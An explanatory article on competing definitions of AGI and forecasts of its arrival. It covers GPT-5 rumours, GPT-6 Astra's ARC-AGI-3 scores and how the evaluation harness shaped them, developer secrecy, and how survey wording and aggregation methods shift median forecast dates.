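# Whether AGI is near: how undisclosed training runs and the pace of progress affect forecasts of its arrival

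## What AGI means and what a forecast of its arrival states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Several AI companies name it as their goal, and forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to 2050 and later. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because forecasters often use "AGI" to mean different events. Some also comes from missing information. The companies that train the most capable models publish little about how they do it and use new models internally before the public sees them, so outsiders have to forecast without fully knowing what AI can already do.

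OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, reported his remark alongside criticism from outside evaluators who found the testing opaque. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but denied that its best-known test result proves AGI, and complained that outsiders know little about how it works. Whether Brockman's claim is justified depends on the definition of AGI and on facts that mostly only OpenAI knows.

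### Five definitions

An early definition, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes from 1997, was about machines usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later ones are mostly about matching people at tasks. That still leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum observes in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

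OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to be good at many kinds of work and do them without someone directing each step. On a plain reading, this includes physical labour. The Charter doesn't specify a test, who would judge the result, or whether "most" means most tasks, most jobs or most wages.

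Metaculus, a website on which volunteers forecast public questions, takes the opposite approach and writes out resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether a forecast event has happened. It has two questions on the subject. The easier one now asks about "weakly general AI". In an older wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must be able to:

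- pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
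- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. It must, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

The harder Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari.

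The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong general forecasting record. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The event panelists forecast is more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists.

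AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, prefers the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and asked when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. This is a very high bar, since "every task" includes surgery and wiring a house. They asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though they should have been close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but suggest that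 the wording or the preceding questions may be responsible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

The remaining definition expresses AGI as a score. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide a standard psychological model of human cognition into ten abilities, each counting for 10% of the score, including reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and vision. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. Both get zero for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with requests such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. They leave out physical skills and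 say the score does not predict automation.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes the equal weights, asking whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent at all. With ten equal parts, such a system could still score 90%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to give this gap more weight than the score does. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he told reporters at the GPT-5 launch that AGI will have arrived when AI can learn continuously.

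The definitions also differ in how they treat a model that exists only inside a company. FRI requires a commercial product, so a secret system does not count. Metaculus sets the date at the first public description of the system and its capabilities, and accepts a credible statement by the developer as proof. A Metaculus forecast could therefore be exactly right under these rules even if the system first ran months earlier. HLMI and the Hendrycks score depend on what machines can do, regardless of who has access to them.

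### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

The evidence on any particular model comes mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The score depends both on the model and on the tools, memory and time that the testers allow it.

Astra is a good example of this. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, an AI agent enters game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans solve essentially all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize does not regard either result as proof of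 AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

Astra comes closer to the autonomy in the Charter's definition than OpenAI's earlier models did, but it still appears to fall short on "most work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists OpenAI's own figures: 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating workflows of several steps. Astra is hard to describe as better than people at most jobs when it fails more than half of the workflows in a test, though the comparison is loose without human scores on the same tasks.

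Astra would do much better on "weakly general AI". In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a count by Ethan Mollick, who writes widely on AI, that earlier models had met three of the four tests: GPT-4.5 the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. The "unified" clause requires a single system to pass all four, but it would be surprising if Astra failed the tests that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had passed. The remaining test was the Atari game. Astra's results in unfamiliar games suggest that it could learn this one too, though that is an inference, not a demonstration. The SAT condition also limits how many SAT exams the training data may contain, and only OpenAI can check whether Astra's data meets that limit.

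The harder Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, and OpenAI's launch claims, which are about software, computer use, mathematics and science, include no evidence of that. HLMI is further off still, since it covers all physical work. FRI excludes physical work but requires the level of a top-tenth professional in *every* non-physical occupation, and 59.3% on office tasks is far below that. Most of the doubt about the Hendrycks score concerns long-term memory. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter helps Astra keep track of what it is doing within a game, but the Hendrycks definition requires a system to apply, days later and unprompted, a preference somebody mentioned once.

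So Astra plausibly meets one of the definitions, or fails only its video game requirement, and misses at least three of the others. People using different definitions could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI is here or decades away.

### What a forecast states

A date such as "AGI by 2047" is shorthand for a probability distribution, a curve that gives the chance that AGI exists by each year. The median arrival year is the point where the curve reaches 50%, so the forecaster considers AGI as likely to come after that year as before it. The spread of years around the median matters as much as the median itself. In 2025, the Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) also listed a harder question, with a median of June 2033 and a range from October 2028 to June 2045 that covers only the middle half of the probability.

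Researchers can calculate a group's median forecast in more than one way. FRI reports the middle answer from its experts. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. The two methods can give different results when a minority holds extreme views.

A further complication is the condition that some forecasts carry. FRI's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and then, *assuming that it does*, a median year of 2050. It is tempting to report this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, which is wrong. The 2050 figure ignores the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. To put it back, multiply:

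chance of AGI by a given year = chance of AGI before 2100 × chance by that year, given arrival before 2100

FRI also gives the years for 25% and 75% on the conditional curve, so the calculation is easy to do for several dates.

| Year | Chance, given arrival before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

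The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Drawing a straight line between the curve's 50% and 75% points puts this halfway point at about 2057, so the unconditional median is about seven years later than the one in the headline. This is approximate, since the figures are medians of separate answers and there may be no single expert who holds this exact curve. The gap grows as the chance of arrival falls. If the chance of arrival before 2100 were 50%, the unconditional median would be 2100, and if the chance were any lower, there would be no unconditional median this century, however early the conditional one was.

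### How developers make a model, and what they can keep to themselves

A forecaster who wants to go beyond surveys has to reason about how models improve. A training run is the computation that produces a model. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it a dependable assistant. Post-training does more to make it dependable, and it is also where the model learns to reason at length and carry out tasks. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

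The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest runs take more than 10^25. A finished model also uses computation each time it answers. Reasoning models write out long intermediate work before answering, and more of it usually helps on hard problems, so the same model can look weaker or stronger depending on how much its operator spends on computation. FRI's standard for AGI takes cost into account, so a system that could do a lawyer's job only at fifty times the lawyer's pay would not qualify.

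A developer can withhold facts at each of these points, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time. Without the most basic fact, training compute, outsiders cannot tell whether a better model came from a bigger run or a better method. The difference matters for predicting further progress, because developers run short of money and chips but may not run short of ideas in the same way. A developer can also withhold information about its data, including whether the data contained questions from a benchmark on which the model later did well. It can also keep its method secret, including the model's design and the details of its reinforcement learning. Marcus complained about this secrecy in Astra's case because not knowing what is inside the system made him less confident of what it can and cannot do.

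A developer can choose which of an unreleased model's scores to disclose. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it work on open problems in mathematics and announced that it had solved ten. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a LessWrong essay that collects reactions to the news, includes a warning that the computer-checkable proofs did not by themselves guarantee that all ten results establish what they claim. It also quotes a remark that the team had not spent much computation on each problem and could have gone much further. Outsiders learned that an unreleased model was very good at mathematics, but not what it had failed at or how long OpenAI had known.

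Finally, a developer can keep secret how much of its research AI already does. This is perhaps the hardest fact for outsiders to learn and the one that could affect a forecast most, because AI that speeds up AI research makes later systems arrive sooner. Experts disagree about how strong this effect could be, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If it is strong, progress inside a company could speed up well before outsiders see any sign of it in a released model.

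## The claim that GPT-5 would be AGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within two weeks, on 27 March, Siqi Chen (2023), a co-founder of a financial software company, wrote on Twitter that, from what he had heard, OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 in December and "expects it to achieve agi". He reasoned that people would therefore argue about whether GPT-5 was AGI, and that this meant it would be.

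Further down the thread, Chen took some of this back. He said he had not meant that the whole company believed it, only that "non zero people there believe it will get there". That would be true if a single employee believed it, whereas "OpenAI expects" sounds like the company's position. The original post got about 2,700 likes, and the qualification got 136. When a reader objected that Sam Altman had recently said he did not believe this, Chen replied that GPT-5 would get there "for some reasonable definition of it", but did not say which definition.

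News sites picked up the post within days, and several changed it. Digital Trends' *GPT-5 could soon change the world in one incredible way* reproduced it as written. Inquirer Technology's *GPT-5 Might Think Like A Human And Launch This Year* (2023) reported Chen as saying that GPT-5 might launch in December, rather than finish training then. International Business Times' *GPT-5 Could Release By End Of The Year* reported that he expected AGI itself by December. Windows Central's *Get ready for the next big thing in chatting* took the story from BGR, which had taken it from Chen's tweets. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* called Chen a "tech insider and expert", although the career it listed was in financial software, food delivery and virtual reality. It did include his qualification, and Fox Business asked OpenAI for comment but got no immediate reply.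 The five articles broadly agreed, but only because they all relied on the same post.

In April, Altman responded to a different document, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to Altman, an earlier version said that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Gizmodo quoted him as telling an event at MIT, "We are not, and won't for some time." The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) reported this as confirmation. Altman added that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues, but AIwire (2023) pointed out that he did not say what they were.

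*GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Altman repeated the denial twice. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training the model that would become GPT-5 in the next six months. In June he said the company was "nowhere close to it". If OpenAI kept to the plan he described in May, training could not have begun before mid-November, about six weeks before the end of December, when Chen's post said it would finish. So that schedule was probably wrong, or already out of date when Chen heard it. Altman's denials did not address the post's other claim, about what people at OpenAI expected of GPT-5, but he did tell the senators that AGI might take a long time and that he was not sure.

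### Why nobody outside could check it

Chen did not name his source, so nobody could check how that person knew or whether they were involved in the training. OpenAI did not announce when its training runs started or how large they were, so there was no public record to compare the claim with, only indirect evidence. In February 2023, Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's graphics card sales that GPT-5 was already being trained. The Decoder noted that this conflicted with what Altman said in April. Sales figures can show that a company has enough chips for a large run, but not how it is using them.

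Outsiders could verify neither the rumour nor Altman's denial. The denial deserved more weight because he was in a position to know and had a lot to lose by misleading the Senate. But he also had reasons to play down a new model while prominent people were calling for a pause.

The name was also a problem. In March 2023 "GPT-5" meant whatever OpenAI would eventually choose to call GPT-5, as no model had that name yet. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a large advance on the model before, so it was easy to imagine almost anything. Even Marcus, a sceptic, admits in *GPT-5* that he wrongly expected OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable. Chen's claim was about a model that nobody could describe and a milestone that he had not defined, so there was very little anyone could disprove before December.

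OpenAI could have settled the question of the schedule by publishing a dated statement of whether a training run larger than GPT-4's was under way or planned, and when it was due to end. The statement would have had to give the size of the run in FLOP, because a company can truthfully deny training "GPT-5" while it trains something just as large under another name. An outside auditor with access to the computing records could have confirmed the statement without publishing anything about OpenAI's methods.

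To check the claim about AGI, outsiders would have needed a testable version of the definition OpenAI's staff were using, along with the scores they expected the new model to reach. Even that would only have shown what OpenAI expected. Nobody could test whether the expectation was correct until the model existed, and if Altman was telling the truth, nobody had started to train it.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

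OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about twenty months after the date in Chen's post. In January 2025, Altman had raised expectations himself, writing in a blog post quoted by BGR that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, says Altman had implied that GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI.

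At the launch, Altman made a more limited but still ambitious claim. He compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". That describes how well a system answers questions, not whether it can do an expert's job. Altman also named continuous learning as something AGI still needed, which Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, had never heard him do before.

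GPT-5's reception was poor. Newman had drafted an essay on the path to AGI a couple of weeks before the launch and saw no reason to revise it afterward, which he took as a sign of how uneventful GPT-5 was. He did add that GPT-5 automatically determines whether a question needs long reasoning and, according to many reports, often got this wrong.

Marcus was much harsher. He collected errors that users had posted within hours, reported that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess, and noted that it scored lower than Grok 4, a rival model released the month before, on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. About 3,000 users successfully petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. Marcus had been predicting such failures for years, and his account is mostly a list of them. He does concede that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and that it got several of his own questions right.

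The sharpest shift in forecasts on the evening of GPT-5's launch was on Polymarket, a prediction market, where OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But traders were betting on which company would be ahead that month, so the drop doesn't show that they changed their minds about AGI. It is harder to show that the launch changed anyone's forecast of when AGI would arrive. The blog Daily Planet later gathered cautious statements from well-known researchers, including an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AGI was at least a decade away, but he based this on the weakness of current AI agents in general.

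One wrong conclusion people drew from this episode was that GPT-5 was, or would be, AGI. GPT-5's Hendrycks score of 57% and Altman's own remark about continuous learning both count against that.

The other was that the disappointment showed progress had stopped. Marcus wrote that AI had hit a wall, by which he meant that there was real progress on some dimensions and none on others, and that making models larger would not by itself lead to AGI. That is a narrower claim than saying progress had ended, but Daily Planet also quotes him as saying "Game over. AGI is not imminent", which makes the broader reading understandable.

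A bad reception is weak evidence for either version, because disappointment depends on what people expected and what they compared the model with. Altman had encouraged them to expect a great deal. Users mostly compared GPT-5 with Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, both recent, and found little difference. GPT-4 was almost two and a half years old by then, and OpenAI had released much of the improvement since in smaller steps. GPT-5's Hendrycks score was roughly double GPT-4's.

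Marcus was still sceptical in December 2025, as Axios reported in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Nine months later OpenAI released a model that did far better than its predecessors on a test of learning unfamiliar rules, and the argument about AGI started again.

### The same claim about GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. In the same interview, reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he predicted that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven.

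He went further at the Astra launch on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) adds that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in "bits and pieces". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler) quotes a report in which he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Altman seemed less interested when interviewed before the launch. According to Information Age, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" that was "sort of" here already, and said that declaring it would have no significance.

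As in 2023, the hedges soon disappeared. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) omitted them the same day. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which partners with OpenAI and supplies it with chips, posted "AGI has arrived". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or further evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus accusing Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

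This time, however, the model existed and people outside OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize reported both that score and one of 62.7%, and the difference comes from the harness.

### What a harness does to a score

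A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what information it receives with each request. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so it can use information about earlier steps only if the harness sends it again. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, a player who keeps losing track of the plan will do badly, even if each move is clever.

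OpenAI had described the problem five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time, though it could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

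OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then ran Astra on unpublished games, using both its Standard harness, which passes on only the model's own notes, and the Provider Adapter, which uses both of OpenAI's settings. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

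| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More thinking mostly helps with the Standard harness but makes hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra with its reasoning turned off still beats the best Standard result by 34 points. This suggests that Astra could usually work out a game's rules and that its main difficulty in the Standard harness was retaining what it had worked out.

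A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave a score of 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.9%. The change looked suspicious at the time, but the table probably explains it too. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, for different effort settings, and OpenAI says on the page that it reports the highest score at any effort.

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about the changed settings, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's earlier coverage repeated the comparison. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an enormous improvement. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing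 every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so some of Astra's apparent lead may come from software its rivals could also use.

The higher figure seems to me a fairer measure of what Astra can do when properly equipped than critics of the harness may think, since human players also remember their reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize takes the stricter view that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions as well.

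The percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, and don't measure the share of games solved. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

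That is strong evidence that Astra learns the rules of unfamiliar games quickly. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Astra improved much less on other tests. It scored 61 at launch on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that it did worse than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. If Astra had crossed a general threshold, its gains would probably be more widespread.

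Marcus's main question is whether Astra's ability to build a working model of a game carries over to messier situations. He suspects that Astra does best where a computer can check the answer and will have many problems with open-ended work. This fits a longer argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments and that some recent accounts have weakened it to success on benchmarks.

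Marcus also wants to see Astra attempt the ten tasks in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in 2024. As far as he knows, no AI has managed any of them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and that Marcus could have used a definition he had already helped write. The objection is reasonable, but it applies only to the bet and doesn't settle the question of robustness. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a much lower bar. He told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

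## What experts and forecasters estimate

The people arguing about Astra mostly work for AI companies or have criticised the field for years. Larger groups of researchers and forecasters have estimated when AGI will arrive, and their median estimates range from September 2027 to 2050, except on one survey question, where the median was 2116.

The biggest survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which 2,778 AI researchers took part in October 2023. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, so the newer estimate was 21 months old when it appeared. FRI questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Metaculus collects forecasts continuously, and the figures in the table below date from 26 October 2026.

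Other estimates are less well documented. TechBullion (2026) reports that eight forecasters contributed to the January 2026 update from Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They reportedly expect AGI sooner than the team did in 2022, when it gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, but the article does not give the new median. The article also relays statements by several company heads, but it is carelessly written and gives the result of the 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, used the phrase "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI.

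Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" at 50%. By this he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He has since raised his estimate to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

| Who | When | How many | What has to exist | Median or statement | Condition |
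|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 774 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts' later survey | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 | Presumably as in 2023 |
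| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Not given | Commercial system that beats top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists (80% likely) |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Not given | Same | 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 | "Weakly general AI" | September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | About 1,900 | "First general AI system" | November 2030 | None |
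| Samotsvety | January 2026 | 8 | AGI, no definition reported | Not reported | None reported |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | – | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | 1 | AGI, no definition reported | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | None reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | 1 | AGI, undefined | "Sort of" here already | None |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | About the end of November 2026 | 1 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance by 2028 | None reported |
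| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | 1 | AGI, no definition reported | About 50% chance by 2030 | None reported |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | Late 2025 | 1 | AGI, no definition reported | About a decade away | None reported |

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is not in the table because he objects to the method. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so faster improvement in them would not make his forecast date earlier.

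Only some of the individual forecasts can be compared with a median. Hassabis gives a 50% chance by 2030, which is a median of 2030. Amodei's "possibly by 2027" is consistent with a median of 2027 or of 2032. Elon Musk's forecast is even harder to assess because it is conditional. According to TechBullion, he said in January 2026 that AGI would arrive by the end of the year if xAI, his AI company, could build enough infrastructure. He had earlier predicted it for 2025.

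### Turning opinions into a date

Researchers can give survey respondents a probability and ask for the year ("By when is there a 50% chance?"), or give them a year and ask for the probability ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). In surveys about AI, the second form has tended to produce later dates, although both should lead to the same curve. One plausible reason is that people are reluctant to put a high probability on something extraordinary happening soon, while the first form requires them to name a year.

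The survey's organisers then combine the answers, and their choice of method can move the result by years. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 5%. The average is 50%, so averaging their curves, as AI Impacts does, would give a median of 2040, even though three of the five think AGI probably won't exist by then. The middle researcher, at 40%, might not reach 50% until 2050, in which case FRI's method would give 2050. The averaged curve gives a date ten years earlier because two of the researchers are very confident that AGI will exist by 2040.

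Some platforms report a mean, such as the "expected" year of 2036 on Manifold's market, which copies the harder Metaculus question. Even a small chance of AGI arriving in the 2080s makes the mean noticeably later but hardly affects the median, so the six-year gap between 2036 and the Metaculus median doesn't show that the two crowds disagree by six years.

Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examined an influential survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialised field whose members work on building it. They were the group most eager to fill in the questionnaire. Only 29 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

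*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, two of them general meetings for AI and machine learning researchers and one about human-level AI. The conference a respondent attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast in the survey. Those at the human-level AI meeting expected earlier dates and were more certain of them. An organiser can therefore shift a survey's median by changing who is invited. The earlier dates could still be right, since people who expect AGI soon may have good reasons for choosing to work on it.

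AI Impacts tries to avoid the problem by inviting everyone who has published at certain leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its first survey, conducted with other researchers in 2016, in which 352 of the 1,634 people contacted responded (21%). A low response rate can bias the results if people with strong views are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most of the groups of researchers they could compare responded at similar rates, but those who replied may still have held different views from others in the same group.

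Unlike a survey, Metaculus has no closing date. Volunteers choose which questions to answer and can change their forecasts at any time. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the median can change within days of news, but whoever happens to be active can also move it.

Forecasts can also conflict because different volunteers answer different questions and nobody reconciles their answers. On 26 October, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030. The 1,900 people forecasting the first *general* AI system, which should come before superintelligence, gave a median of November 2030. Medians don't strictly add up in this way, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat these dates as accurate to the month.

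### How far the wording moves the date

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides the clearest test of how wording affects forecasts. Its median dates for HLMI and for automating every occupation, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor", are 69 years apart. That gap is three times as wide as the gap between the earliest and latest group medians in the rest of the table.

The order of the dates is odder than the size of the gap. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the researchers put it two generations later.

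Earlier questions may explain some of this difference. Before asking about full automation, the survey asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case, perhaps a surgeon or a job that depends on trust, will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

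The two wordings produced much closer dates at 10% probability than at 50%. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at 50%. The wording seems to have had little effect on whether they thought a surprise was possible soon, but a large effect on how long they expected progress to take without one.

The gap between forecasts for HLMI and full automation appears in several surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation 122 years away, much later than HLMI. In 2022 the median date for full automation was 2164. In the following survey it was 48 years earlier, but still about 70 years after HLMI. A shift that large between consecutive surveys suggests the median is not a settled expert judgement.

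Small changes to a threshold can also shift a forecast by decades. In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and when it would reach 99%. The median answers were 25 and 50 years. That means AGI would arrive in about 2043 or 2068, depending on whether "most cognitive work" means 90% or 99%.

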